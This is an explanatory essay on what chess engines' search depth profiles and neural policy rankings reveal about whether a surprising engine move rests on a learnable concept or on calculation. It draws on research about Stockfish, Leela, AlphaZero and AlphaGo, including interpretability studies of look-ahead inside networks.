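An engine reports its best move after each step of its search, so anyone can record a move's depth profile, which is how its rank and evaluation change as the search goes deeper. In the invented example from the first section, an engine chose a queen retreat over a rook capture. The retreat might have ranked first from the start, or it might have looked poor until depth 20.

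A move's profile may not be a reliable guide to why the move is good. If it were, a move that becomes best only at great depth would depend on calculation, because the engine had to work through particular variations to find it. A move that leads at every depth would rest on something visible in the position, such as an exposed king, and visible features recur in other games. The profile would then be an easy way to check the third premise of the argument for learning from a disagreement, that the move is better for a reason that recurs.

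### Scoring changes of the best move

Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko, computer scientists in Ljubljana, wanted to compare the world champions by how far their moves fell short of an engine's. Players who avoid complications have fewer chances to go wrong, so the comparison needed a measure of how difficult each position was. Guid (2010), in *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving*, describes the one they designed. The engine Crafty searches the position to every depth from 2 to 12. Whenever the best move differs from the one at the previous depth, the method adds the difference between the evaluations of the best and second-best moves at the new depth:

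$$C = \sum_{d=3}^{12} [m_d \neq m_{d-1}] \cdot \left(E_d^{\text{best}} - E_d^{\text{second}}\right)$$

Here $m_d$ is the best move at depth $d$, and the square bracket equals 1 if the best move has changed and 0 if it hasn't. Simply counting the changes would make a position with several equally good moves look hard, even though nobody can make a serious mistake there.

Here is an example with five depths and invented evaluations in pawns, which end at the figures from the first section:

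| Depth | Rook takes a pawn | Knight to the centre | Queen retreats | Best move changes? | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **+0.40** | +0.25 | −0.30 | – | – |
| 3 | +0.30 | **+0.35** | −0.20 | Yes | 0.05 |
| 4 | **+0.35** | +0.30 | −0.05 | Yes | 0.05 |
| 5 | +0.25 | +0.20 | **+0.60** | Yes | 0.35 |
| 6 | +0.15 | +0.10 | **+0.95** | No | 0 |

The total is 0.45, and most of it comes from the queen retreat becoming the top-ranked move. The two earlier changes add little because they were between moves of almost equal value.

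The champions made larger errors in positions that scored higher on the measure. The method itself probably produces part of this effect, since a position scores high only if the engine's evaluations of the moves differ widely, and a wrong move in such a position counts as a larger error. By this measure, Capablanca also faced far fewer difficult positions than Tal, which matches their reputations.

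Guid warns that the measure suits averages over many positions and shouldn't be used to compare single ones. The example shows why. If the queen retreat had led by only 0.02 at depth 5 and widened its lead at depth 6, the total would have been 0.12. If it had led from depth 2, the total would have been zero, even if few people would have found the move.

### Swing and human error

Biswas and Regan, in *Quantifying Depth and Complexity of Thinking and Knowledge*, follow every move through the search, including those that never lead. Let $\delta_{i,d}$ be the amount by which move $i$ trails the best move at depth $d$, scaled down when one side is far ahead. The swing of the move is

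$$\text{sw}(i) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} (\delta_{i,d} - \delta_{i,D})$$

where $D$ is the final depth, 19 in their study. A move that ends up best has $\delta_{i,D} = 0$, so its swing is simply the total of its earlier deficits. In the example, the queen retreat trailed by 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40 before taking the lead. That makes 1.65, or 1.43 after scaling. The rook capture has a negative swing because it looked good early and finished well behind, as a trap does.

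Two further measures describe the whole position. Complexity is

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{1}{D-1}\sum_{d=1}^{D-1} \tau(L_d, L_{d+1})$$

where $L_d$ is the list of moves and their evaluations at depth $d$, and $\tau$ is a correlation that equals 1 when two lists agree and −1 when one reverses the other. Biswas and Regan adjust it so that bad moves hardly count. The relative depth $\rho$ is the depth by which half of the total change in the moves' values has happened, with later changes weighted more heavily. Difficulty is $\kappa \cdot \rho$, so it is highest when the order keeps changing and much of the change comes late.

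They applied these measures to tournament games from 2006 to 2009, in groups of players within 10 points of 2200, 2300 and so on up to 2700, and to all 900 games of the 2013 World Blitz Championship, whose players had an average rating of 2611. Their counts give the following shares of positions in which the player chose Stockfish's move:

| Measure | Range | Rated 2200 | Rated 2700 | World Blitz |
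|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing of the best move | Under 1 | 62% | 72% | 60% |
| | 4 to 5 | 21% | 29% | 18% |
| Complexity | Under 0.2 | 75% | 84% | 71% |
| | 0.6 to 0.8 | 27% | 33% | 27% |
| Difficulty | Under 1 | 85% | 91% | 80% |
| | 4 to 5 | 32% | 40% | 31% |

Stronger players did better in every row, but their results declined about as steeply from easy to hard positions as those of weaker players. In blitz, players with an average rating above 2600 did slightly worse than players rated 2200 with at least 90 minutes on the clock.

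When two moves tie for best at depth 19, their final evaluations can't explain why players prefer one of them. Earlier research had found that players chose the move the engine listed first 58% of the time and the second 42%. Biswas and Regan found that the first move had a lower average swing, 1.27 compared with 1.99. People therefore seem to prefer moves that already look good after a short search.

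However, Biswas and Regan estimate that Stockfish at these settings played at a level of about 2650, below the strongest group of players whose moves it evaluated. Its final choice was also least settled when the ranking changed late in the search, so some of the apparent human errors were probably the engine's.

*Depth of Satisficing* (Regan, 2015) reports a larger study, with newer engines, of 1.08 million moves by players rated from 1300 to 2800. It considered only mistakes. At low search depths, the mistakes scored higher on average than the best moves, and at some depth the order reversed. This crossover depth was close to zero for novices and rose steadily with rating to just over 10 for the best players. It was lower when players were short of time.

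Regan's example comes from the 2008 world championship match. Vladimir Kramnik captured a pawn with his knight, and Stockfish 6 rated the capture favorably from depth 9 to depth 14. At depth 15 it found Viswanathan Anand's refutation, a knight sacrifice on the twelfth ply that let a pawn through to promote. Kramnik missed the sacrifice and lost.

These results show that people have trouble finding moves that emerge late. They may be unable to calculate far enough, or they may lack an idea that would have made the calculation unnecessary. Even Anand's refutation fits both explanations. Sacrificing a piece to free a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop) is an idea every strong player knows, and here it happened to come twelve plies into the line.

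### Moves that had never led before

A depth profile also depends on where the search stops. Heinz (1998) had the engine DarkThought search 343 positions to depth 14 and compared the results with an earlier experiment on Crafty. At depths 11 to 14, both engines still changed their best move in an average of 16% of searches. Between 30% and 50% of the new best moves were "fresh", meaning they hadn't been best at any earlier depth. Many of the others had been best two or three depths earlier. Heinz explains in *Experimental Results* (1999) that this typically happens when several good moves have nearly equal scores and alternate as the best move.

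Multiplying the two figures suggests that at each extra ply, roughly 5% to 8% of positions got a best move that had not been best at any shallower depth. In Heinz's results for 107 middlegame positions, DarkThought found 27 such moves between depths 11 and 14, and Crafty found 30, though a position could produce more than one. A researcher who collects disagreement positions at a fixed depth will therefore include some engine moves that a slightly deeper search would replace, and miss others that it would find. Even a move that was best at every depth searched may be replaced at a greater depth.

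Heinz saw no conclusive sign that changes of best move become rarer with depth. Guid found a clear decline in a much larger set of more than 40,000 positions. Where the final evaluation lay between 0 and +1, Crafty changed its best move in 36% of positions at depth 3 and 23% at depth 12, and about a third of the changes at depth 12 were still to moves that had not been best at any shallower depth. Where the evaluation was +2 or more, Crafty changed its best move at depth 12 in 18% of positions. So a move's ranking may stay stable partly because one side is winning, whatever the reason for the move.

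### What the depth number measures

Each engine has its own rules for pruning and for extending forcing lines, so a move that appears at depth 25 in one engine and depth 40 in another didn't necessarily take the second engine more work.

The evaluation function makes an even larger difference. In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, Guid and Bratko gave ten program versions the same position from a 1914 game and let each search it to depth 12. The evaluations ranged from +0.20 to −0.35, and two successive versions of Deep Shredder differed by 0.35.

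Better evaluation also reduces how often the best move changes as the search deepens. Guid ran Crafty, Shredder and two versions of Rybka on the same positions, and the stronger programs changed their best move less often. The number of changes alone can't measure quality, because a program that always chose the alphabetically first move would never change its choice. Among good engines, though, the pattern suggests that stronger ones find moves early in the search that weaker ones find only at greater depth.

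An engine's verdict on a position can also change as engines and computers improve. Copeland, in *10 Positions Chess Engines Just Don't Understand*, recalls that Kramnik relied on an engine to prepare an opening line for his 2004 match with Peter Leko. The engine evaluated the position as winning for Kramnik. Leko let his own engine run longer, found a mating attack for his side, and won the game. By the time Copeland wrote, engines gave the correct verdict immediately. The position was the same, so the time needed to find the attack in 2004 depended on the engines and computers then available.

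The depth at which an engine first prefers a move can be misleading, as AlphaZero's bishop move Bg5 shows. A contributor to *AlphaZero*, a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, reported that Stockfish 8 needed 45 hours on a four-core computer and a depth of 51 to find the move. AlphaZero played it in a game after searching far fewer positions. In a depth-20 search from the same thread, Bg5 ranked seventh but trailed the top move by only 24 centipawns. A small improvement in the evaluation function might have put it first without a deeper search.

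More search can't always make up for such a weakness. In a 2026 experiment described in *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre*, a forum user gave Houdini, once a dominant engine, 15 minutes against nine seconds for Stockfish 18, and Houdini still couldn't match it. Stockfish has improved in both search and evaluation since Houdini's day, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Advantages beyond the horizon

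An engine misses any event beyond the end of its search that its evaluation function doesn't anticipate. Hans Berliner named this problem the horizon effect in 1973. Suppose a regrouping of White's pieces wins a pawn on White's twelfth move, which is ply 23. An engine whose evaluation function rewards the new arrangement will rank the plan highly within a few plies. An engine that counts only material may not do so until its search reaches the capture.

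The second engine's rankings don't distinguish a lasting positional advantage from a trick that happens to work on ply 23. Depth profiles therefore don't reliably separate deep calculation from transferable concepts. A slow regrouping such as Qc1 may lead only at high depth, yet it is the kind of idea that people might learn. A three-ply trick that depends on an accident of the position can lead at every depth from 3 onwards, although nothing about it recurs in other positions.

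Fortresses, positions in which one side has more material but can't break through the other's defences, are an extreme case. Guid gives an example from a manual by the trainer Mark Dvoretsky, in which White can capture Black's queen with a knight. Every leading program of the time preferred this capture. But Black's pawn recaptures, which closes the position, and White can no longer win. The correct plan is to leave the queen alone, bring the king up the board and capture a weak pawn. The engines' preference was wrong even though it rested on a visible feature, the extra material.

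How a move's evaluation changes with depth can provide information that its ranking doesn't. In positions that Rybka considered clearly won at depth 12, its average evaluation rose from 2.49 at depth 3 to 3.75 at depth 12, because deeper searches get closer to the win. The evaluations didn't grow steadily in 20 of Dvoretsky's fortresses, which Rybka searched to depth 20. Guid and Bratko (2017) returned to the idea with Stockfish 8 in *Influence of Search Depth on Position Evaluation* and proposed using these changes in evaluation to detect fortresses.

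Part of the rise in the evaluations of won positions is a selection effect, because Guid sorted positions by their evaluation at depth 12 and so favoured those whose evaluations had already risen. Testing 20 known fortresses doesn't show how often the method would mistake a slow win for a fortress. Still, an advantage that stays large without growing as the search deepens is a good reason to play the position out before looking for the idea behind the engine's move.

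Strong engines have misjudged fortresses even recently. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) describes an April 2025 game in which Leela gave up its queen to build one. Stockfish evaluated the position as almost certainly won for itself, but the game was drawn after 132 moves. McShane, a grandmaster, says that humans can easily see why.

The weakness lasted partly because fortresses are rare. *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that changes to Stockfish must pass a series of test games, and detecting fortresses hadn't added enough strength to justify the extra code. In 2026, though, Stockfish's developers announced that version 18 evaluates fortresses significantly better than its predecessors. As it searches, it adjusts its evaluations according to the patterns it has found.

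An engine can misjudge a position and still choose the right move. The physicist Roger Penrose composed a locked position in which Black has a huge material advantage but can't win. Datta, in *CHESS#1244*, noted that engines evaluated the position as lost for White but still found all the moves that draw. When an engine and a human disagree about a position, the engine's move is therefore worth checking separately from its score.

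### Shirov's bishop sacrifice

Alexei Shirov played the most famous move of this kind against Veselin Topalov at Linares in 1998. Each side had a king, some pawns and a bishop, with the bishops on squares of opposite colours. Such endings are often drawn even when one side is two pawns ahead, as Shirov was here with Black, because neither bishop can contest the squares the other controls. Shirov needed to get his king to e4 before White's king could reach e3, but his bishop on f5 was in the way. He played 47...Bh3, putting the bishop where a pawn could take it.

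The bishop sacrifice clears f5 and attacks the pawn on g2, so Black gains the time he needs. Topalov took the bishop, Black's king reached e4 two moves later, and Topalov resigned after Black's 53rd move. The sequence from the sacrifice to Black's last move, including both, is only thirteen plies long. The explanation is also short: the king's route to the passed pawns was worth more than the bishop. Copeland says almost any titled player would recognise the move immediately, although its fame must help.

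Engines took much longer. Users posted their results in two TalkChess threads, *Shirov's Bh3, Houdini solves it* (with entries from December 2016) and *How fast can your engine see the solution to this position?* (2021).

| Engine | Depth at which it chose Bh3 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Macfish 8.2, 2016, 18 threads | 28 | 3 seconds |
| Macfish 8.2, 2016, one core | 36 | 19 seconds |
| Stockfish, 2016, with tablebases | Not by depth 67 | Over 3 minutes |
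| Stockfish 12, 2021, one thread | 57 | 1 minute 39 seconds |
| RubiChess, 2021, one thread | 61 | 16 minutes 31 seconds |
| Stockfish 13, 2021, with some seven-piece tablebases | Not given | 3–4 seconds |

The times are only a rough guide because the computers differed, but the table still shows that there is no single depth at which engines find the move. Newer engines weren't always quicker. One user complained that Houdini 5 missed the move after searching 20 billion positions, and blamed pruning, which can easily discard a move that gives away a bishop.

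Bh3 also appeared late because the engines overrated the alternatives. Just before it found Bh3, Macfish on one core preferred 47...Be4 and put Black 1.85 pawns ahead. Users in the threads regarded every move except Bh3 as a draw. If they were right, the correct score for Be4 was 0.00, and Bh3 had to overtake a mistaken evaluation. Stockfish 13's quick success fits this explanation, since tablebases identify many of the drawn endings. But tablebases weren't always enough, as the 2016 version of Stockfish shows.

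These timings all predate Stockfish 18, so a current engine may take a different amount of time. They still show that an idea one person found at the board and others can understand in a sentence can have the same depth profile as a very long calculation.

### Comparing several engines

A profile is more informative if it uses several engines and follows both the engine's move and the predicted human move. Each engine needs to search both moves to the same depth. In a won ending from the 1954 world championship match, Guid found that Crafty preferred the pawn move a6 to the knight move Ne6 at every depth from 7 to 17. But Ne6 scored 3.82 at depth 17 and a6 scored 3.73 at depth 13, so an engine that searched Ne6 four plies deeper than a6 would have wrongly chosen Ne6. For comparing engines, the number of positions searched is a better measure of effort than the reported depth, though some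 engines take much longer per position than others.

It also helps to see which of the two evaluations changed. If the human move's evaluation drops suddenly, as it did for Kramnik's capture, the engine has probably found a refutation, and there may be nothing special about the move it prefers. If the evaluation of the engine's move rises gradually over many depths, the advantage may be lasting, and the evaluation function may measure only part of it. A sudden rise is more typical of a specific tactical point, but Bh3 also rose suddenly, from below 1.85 to 5.27 within a single depth on one core.

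A move is most promising for a learner when one engine ranks it first almost at once and another does so only after a long search. The first engine's evaluation function probably contains something that the second's lacks, and a person might be able to learn it. If every engine needs a long search, the move is more likely to depend on calculation, but the engines may all lack the same concept, as they long did with fortresses. If every engine ranks the move first immediately and people still miss it, the reason is unlikely to be a deep calculation, though it could be a short tactic.

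Agreement between engines is weaker evidence than it used to be. Stockfish's developers say they can now train its networks on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. If both engines rank a move highly at low depth, Stockfish may have learned that ranking from Leela.

Even comparing many engines on one position can't establish that the reason for a move applies in other positions. Researchers could test this by adding a suspected feature, such as a king's route to its passed pawns, to an engine's evaluation function. If the engine then found the best move with less search in positions that weren't used to identify the feature, the reason would apply more widely in a form that a program can use, though a person might not be able to.

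## Moves a network prefers without search

Before a neural engine such as Leela begins to search, its policy network gives every legal move a probability. If the surprising move already has the highest probability, the engine didn't need a long search to find it. This suggests that the network recognised a pattern that will occur in other games, and therefore that the move is based on a concept. By the same reasoning, a move that ranks first only after thousands of simulations depends on calculation.

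### How well networks play without search

The best support for this argument is that networks play very well without tree search. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind presented a network with 270 million parameters that reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. The rating depends heavily on the opponents. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, point out that the same network rated only 2299 in a tournament against other programs, and *CHSM8* (2026) gives it 2505 from games against Stockfish. Miłosz and colleagues call such networks masters rather than grandmasters, partly because nobody has tested them in slow games.

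DeepMind's network is an imperfect example of play without search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) notes that its result came from a learned value function. Instead of choosing from a policy, the program estimates the value of every legal move and plays the best one, which amounts to a search one ply deep. Monroe and colleagues provide a purer test with a 191-million-parameter network they trained for Leela. Their network reached 2374 by playing the move with the highest policy probability and 2466 by comparing the values of the positions after each legal move, on a scale that puts DeepMind's network at 2299.

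A network that chooses its move in a single pass must have learned something that holds across many positions. It can't work through thousands of variations one by one, and it can't look up the answer because most positions after the opening are new. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke one of Leela's networks down into thousands of simpler components, some of which respond to familiar ideas, such as a possible exchange of queens or a square where the enemy queen threatens mate.

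Miłosz and colleagues measured how often the same network could carry out a forced mate without search:

| Length of the mate | Solved |
|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 98.8% |
| 3 moves | 92.6% |
| 4 moves | 77.2% |
| 5 moves | 58.0% |

The network is given the new position after each reply, so it doesn't have to find the whole mate at once. If a mate in five is about as hard, after a correct first move, as the mates in four in the table, the network finds that first move about 75% of the time (58.0 divided by 77.2). For a person, a mate in five is a typical calculation problem. The network must either recognise these positions or calculate in some way that doesn't look like a search.

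Search still makes an engine much stronger. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes an engine that rates 1,658 when it plays from its policy alone and 3,251 with 100,000 simulations per move. At that difference, the version without search should score about one point in 10,000 games. So the policy often misranks moves in positions that affect the result, and its first choice can't replace the move the engine chooses after searching.

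### A policy trained on the results of searches

Leela's policy network, like AlphaZero's, gets its knowledge from search in the first place. If $N_a$ is the number of visits to move $a$ in a search from a self-play game, the training target for that move is

$$\pi_a = \frac{N_a^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N_b^{1/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ is a constant that makes the target sharper or flatter. At $\tau = 1$, the target is simply the move's share of the visits. Training then adjusts the network's probabilities $p_a$ to reduce the cross-entropy

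$$L = -\sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a$$

This is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the target. In the games that Monroe and colleagues used, each search covered 600 positions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of them produced this result:

| Move | Policy before training | Visits | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen retreats | 2% | 420 | 70% |
| Rook takes a pawn | 55% | 120 | 20% |
| Knight to the centre | 25% | 36 | 6% |
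| All other moves together | 18% | 24 | 4% |

The cross-entropy is 3.0 before training and would fall to 0.87 if the policy matched the target exactly. Someone who later sees the network rank the retreat first without search might think it has an intuition for queen retreats, although the search needed 600 simulations to discover that this one was good.

The target, like an evaluation gap, doesn't include the reason for the move. A move could receive 420 visits because of a general principle about queens or because of a one-off capture.

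Still, a reason that recurs across positions should affect training differently from a coincidence in one position. The network uses the same parameters for every position, so a recurring reason will push them in the same direction repeatedly, while a coincidence will push them once and other positions will mostly undo its effect. If the network ranks a move first in a position it has never seen, that is some evidence that the reason for the move recurs, even if it took a search to discover originally. Human concepts can develop in the same way, since a teacher may have needed years of analysis to find a rule that a student can apply in seconds.

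But the recurring reason might not be one compact idea. The network could have learned thousands of narrow patterns, each useful in a few positions. Together these could produce strong play without giving a person anything to learn. The network could also have learned that queen retreats tend to be good in such positions without learning why.

### Looking ahead inside a single pass

The argument also depends on the assumption that a network can't calculate without a search, but there is good evidence that it can, at least in tactical positions. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a Leela network with 109 million parameters and 15 layers. The network keeps separate internal numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can see which squares matter at each stage of processing.

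They wanted positions that were hard to solve by simple rules of thumb, and started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles. They kept a puzzle only if it passed three tests:

- A much smaller network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of 10% or less.
- Leela gave each of them at least 50%.
- The small network gave the opponent's first reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced.

About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives mate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, it should represent something about h4 before it chooses the knight move.

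The first experiment used activation patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the network on the original position.
2. Change one detail of the board, such as a pawn, so that the solution no longer works. The change should make little difference to the small network, which means that it is hard to notice without looking ahead.
3. Run the network on the changed position and save its activations.
4. Run it on the original position again, but replace the activations for one square at one layer with the saved ones.
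5. Measure how much less likely the correct move becomes.

If the correct move becomes much less likely, the network was relying on what it had stored on that square. Replacing the tenth-layer activations for the square where the third ply ends (h4 in the example) had an average effect equivalent to lowering the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. The most important square in each puzzle other than this one, the changed square and the square where the first ply ends had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

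In the second experiment, Jenner and colleagues studied how information moves between squares. Attention heads move it, and one head in the twelfth layer often carried information from the third ply's square to the first ply's square (from h4 to g6 in the example). The researchers set the single number that controls this connection to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. The network has about 1.5 million such numbers, and setting the head's other 4,095 to zero typically had much less effect.

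Finally, they trained a probe, a small program for reading a particular fact from a network's activations. Given the square where the first ply ends, it recovered the solver's next move, two plies later, with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random parameters, so the probe wasn't computing the answer by itself.

These results are strong evidence that Leela represents future moves and uses them to choose the current one. But the 92% figure applies only to the selected puzzles, which all have nearly forced lines and which Leela solves. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they didn't test whether it compares several lines.

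In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the experiments to longer lines and found information about moves up to the seventh ply, the solver's fourth move. The probe's accuracy at the seventh ply was low, though better than on a random network. The head that Jenner and colleagues had identified also carried information back from the fifth and seventh plies, so the network seems to reuse one mechanism at different distances.

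Cruz also examined 609 positions in which Leela was split about evenly between two good moves. Disrupting the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, which may mean it had been comparing the two. But Cruz can't rule out that all this is sophisticated pattern matching. The distinction between pattern matching and looking ahead may not be sharp, because a network could learn the pattern that a rook's square matters if a piece lands on a certain square and a pawn takes it.

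These findings weaken the inference from "the network didn't search" to "the move doesn't depend on calculation". A move can be the policy's first choice because the network computed a specific sequence of three or five plies. The reason may be peculiar to that position, like the three-ply trick that never recurs. But a single pass seems to have room for only a few short lines. If the move is better because of a broad tree of variations, the network can't have examined that tree and must have learned to choose the move without it.

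Nobody has run these experiments on quiet moves such as Qc1. Miłosz and colleagues remark that studies of how these networks work internally rely almost entirely on tactical puzzles. Look-ahead may matter much less in strategic positions, where few replies are forced.

### Correct moves that disappear

A low policy ranking doesn't show that a move needs calculation, just as a first-place ranking doesn't prove that a move rests on a concept. A network can identify a move partway through its computation and still rank it low in its final output.

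Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined the same Leela network layer by layer. To see which move the network would play if it stopped at a given layer, they switched off all the later layers and fed the result into the part of the network that chooses moves. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some middle layer but not in the final output. They call these forgotten puzzles.

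They collected 8,648 of them with filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues. Under the same filters there were 23,601 puzzles that the network solved, so forgetting is common among hard tactical positions. The forgotten moves have a recognisable character:

- 87.3% of the puzzles involve a sacrifice.
- 76.9% of the correct moves give check.
- In 68.3% of the puzzles, the network plays a quiet move instead.
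- In 97.0%, its own value network prefers the position after the correct move to the position after the move it chose.

With 15 layers, some correct moves would appear at a middle layer by luck. Luck probably isn't the main explanation, because Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results. Their probe recovered the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the network's last processing step.

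Sandmann and colleagues think that the late layers favour safe play. To test this, they adjusted the network's activations after a late layer so that it put less weight on guarding against the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. But the same adjustment also solved 34.4% of a separate set of puzzles, none of which the network had solved at any layer. Winning moves in puzzles are usually aggressive, so making the network more aggressive will help with many puzzles, whatever caused the original failure. The 71.7% recovery rate therefore supports the explanation, but it is probably higher than the share of forgotten puzzles where a preference for safety was the only problem.

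The late layers improve the network's play overall. Its rating was 2268 with all its layers and only 1670 when it stopped one layer early. Favoring safe moves presumably helps in most games but fails in the rare positions where a sacrifice wins.

Lin and colleagues found an extreme case in a newer Leela network. White can mate in one move by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for taking a knight with a pawn. When they switched off a component that detects White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 90.6%. They attribute the error to excessive weight on defence. Such failures are rare. Miłosz and colleagues found that the same network plays 99.9% of mates in one.

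Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles to test whether the policy had learned to reject sacrifices by imitating searches that rejected them. The search ranked the correct move first in 99.4% of the puzzles and gave it 93.1% of the visits on average, so the network would have learned to play the right move if these positions had occurred in training. A policy's ranking is therefore only an approximate record of what a search would find, and its errors are biased in one direction.

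This matters for finding concepts because many of the best-known ones involve sacrifices. The queen sacrifice in a smothered mate is the kind of move the late layers tend to reject. Anyone who discards moves the policy doesn't rank first will lose some of the most teachable ideas.

A better method is to look at the whole ranking. Miłosz and colleagues examined 6,840 puzzle positions in which Leela's policy chose the wrong move, and found that it ranked the solution second in 71% of them. They then trained the network further through self-play without search. After this training, the policy chose many of the solutions it had narrowly missed, but none of the 390 to which it had originally given less than 5%. Looking only at the top choice treats a move ranked second at 25% the same as one ranked twentieth at 0.1%, although the network has plainly learned something that favours the first.

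### Concepts or memorised positions

A policy could also do well because it has memorised common arrangements of pieces. Chess960 can test this because it shuffles the back row, which makes opening knowledge useless but leaves most strategic ideas intact. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) uses Chess960 to study DeepMind's 270-million-parameter network.

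They chose six human concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). They trained probes to detect each concept in the network's activations, using positions from ordinary chess, and then tested the probes on 240 Chess960 positions that experts had labelled. With the most successful of their three types of probe, the results were:

| Concept | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
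|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- or c-pawn | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Advancing the f-, g- or h-pawn | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |

In Lomasov and colleagues' own figures, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all six concepts and three types of probe, with an average of 7.6. They describe the drop as 10–20%, which is larger than these figures suggest, and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. The probe in the table kept most of its accuracy after the change.

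Some of the drop may also come from the probes, which were trained on ordinary positions and could have learned features that only occur there. Training them on Chess960 positions didn't help, but this isn't surprising with only 40 examples per concept. The network's own play is better evidence of memorisation. It reportedly plays Chess960 at close to amateur level, so whatever it knows about outposts isn't enough for it to play well from an unfamiliar start.

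The probes' accuracy also fell from 70–85% in the early layers to typically 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues see this as a drift from human ideas towards alien ones. A simpler explanation may be that human concepts fade after the network has used them. Cruz found that information about future moves also becomes harder to read in Leela's last layer, probably because the network needs only the current move by then.

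A probe that detects a concept doesn't show that the concept caused the move. A network may represent a knight outpost and choose a rook move for an unrelated reason. To test whether the concept caused the move, researchers have to intervene on the representation, as Jenner and colleagues did, and see whether the network's choice changes.

### AlphaGo's move 37

AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol is the best-known example of a move that search selected even though the policy network ranked it low. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Players generally thought such a move gave the opponent too much territory along the side. AlphaGo's policy network, which had learned from human games, gave it a probability of about one in ten thousand.

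The selection rule from the first section shows how a search can overcome such a low figure. If all moves look equally good, each one receives visits roughly in proportion to its policy probability. A move with a probability of 0.0001 would wait about 10,000 simulations for its first visit. At that point, with the exploration constant $c$ set to 2, the bonus that the rule gives to each of the other moves is about

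$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{N}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{10{,}000}} = 0.02$$

If the unlikely move's average value stays more than about 0.02 above the others, on the scale from −1 to +1, the search will keep returning to it and it will eventually have the most visits. AlphaGo's rule differed in its details but followed the same principle.

AlphaGo evaluated positions partly with quick simulated games and partly with a value network, which had learned from games the program played against itself and used no search. The value network may have rated the positions after move 37 as favourable almost immediately, because self-play had taught it something about the fifth line that human games had not. In that case, the search did little more than select the move for evaluation. Alternatively, the move may have been rated as ordinary until the search had worked through many specific replies.

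The famous probability for move 37 can't distinguish between these explanations. It came from a network that imitated people, so it measured how unusual the move was for a human, as Maia's predictions do in chess, and not what AlphaGo had learned for itself. A more informative test would use the value network alone to evaluate the position after every legal move. If move 37 ranked near the top, deep calculation was probably unnecessary. A second test could check whether a policy network trained on the results of searches ranks the move highly in positions it hasn't seen.

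Interpreting a policy's preference requires knowing what the policy learned from. If a policy trained on human games ranks a move low, people rarely play it. When a policy trained on search results ranks the same move first in a new position, that is moderate evidence that the reason for the move recurs in a form a network can use. A move that meets both conditions is a good candidate for study, though the reason may still be a short tactic or a collection of patterns too large for a person to learn.

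### What each combination leaves open

The table below applies to a policy trained on searches unless otherwise noted. In a disagreement position, the engine's move belongs in the column for moves the search confirms, and the predicted human move usually belongs in the other column.

| | Search confirms the move | Search rejects the move |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy ranks it first** | A concept; many narrow patterns; a short calculation inside the network; or an error that the policy and value networks share | A sound general idea that fails here because of a specific reply; a misplaced preference for safety; or a good move that the search misjudges |
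| **Policy ranks it low** | A long calculation; a pattern that only the value network has learned; a correct move that the late layers rejected; an idea missing from the human games that trained the policy, as may be true of move 37; or an error in the search | A bad move; or a good one that received too few visits to show its value |

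## Tests of whether an idea can be taught

Search depth and policy rankings give only indirect evidence about whether people can learn from an engine's move. A more direct test is to have players study some positions and see whether they then choose better moves in new ones. If they do, they have probably learned something that recurs across positions. Schut and colleagues came closest to running this test. They searched AlphaZero's network for concepts, taught these to a weaker network, and then tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters.

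### Finding concepts inside AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues started from positions where the final version of AlphaZero and a slightly weaker earlier version chose different moves. They didn't use a human-imitating model in this step. Both versions of AlphaZero were far stronger than any person, so their disagreement doesn't show whether people already knew the idea behind a move, which the researchers tested later.

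For each position, the researchers ran AlphaZero's tree search and compared the line it chose with inferior lines from the same search. Some inferior lines branched off at the first move and others a ply or more later. The researchers assumed that AlphaZero chose its line because a concept was more strongly present in it than in the inferior lines, or less strongly present if the plan was to avoid something, such as losing a piece.

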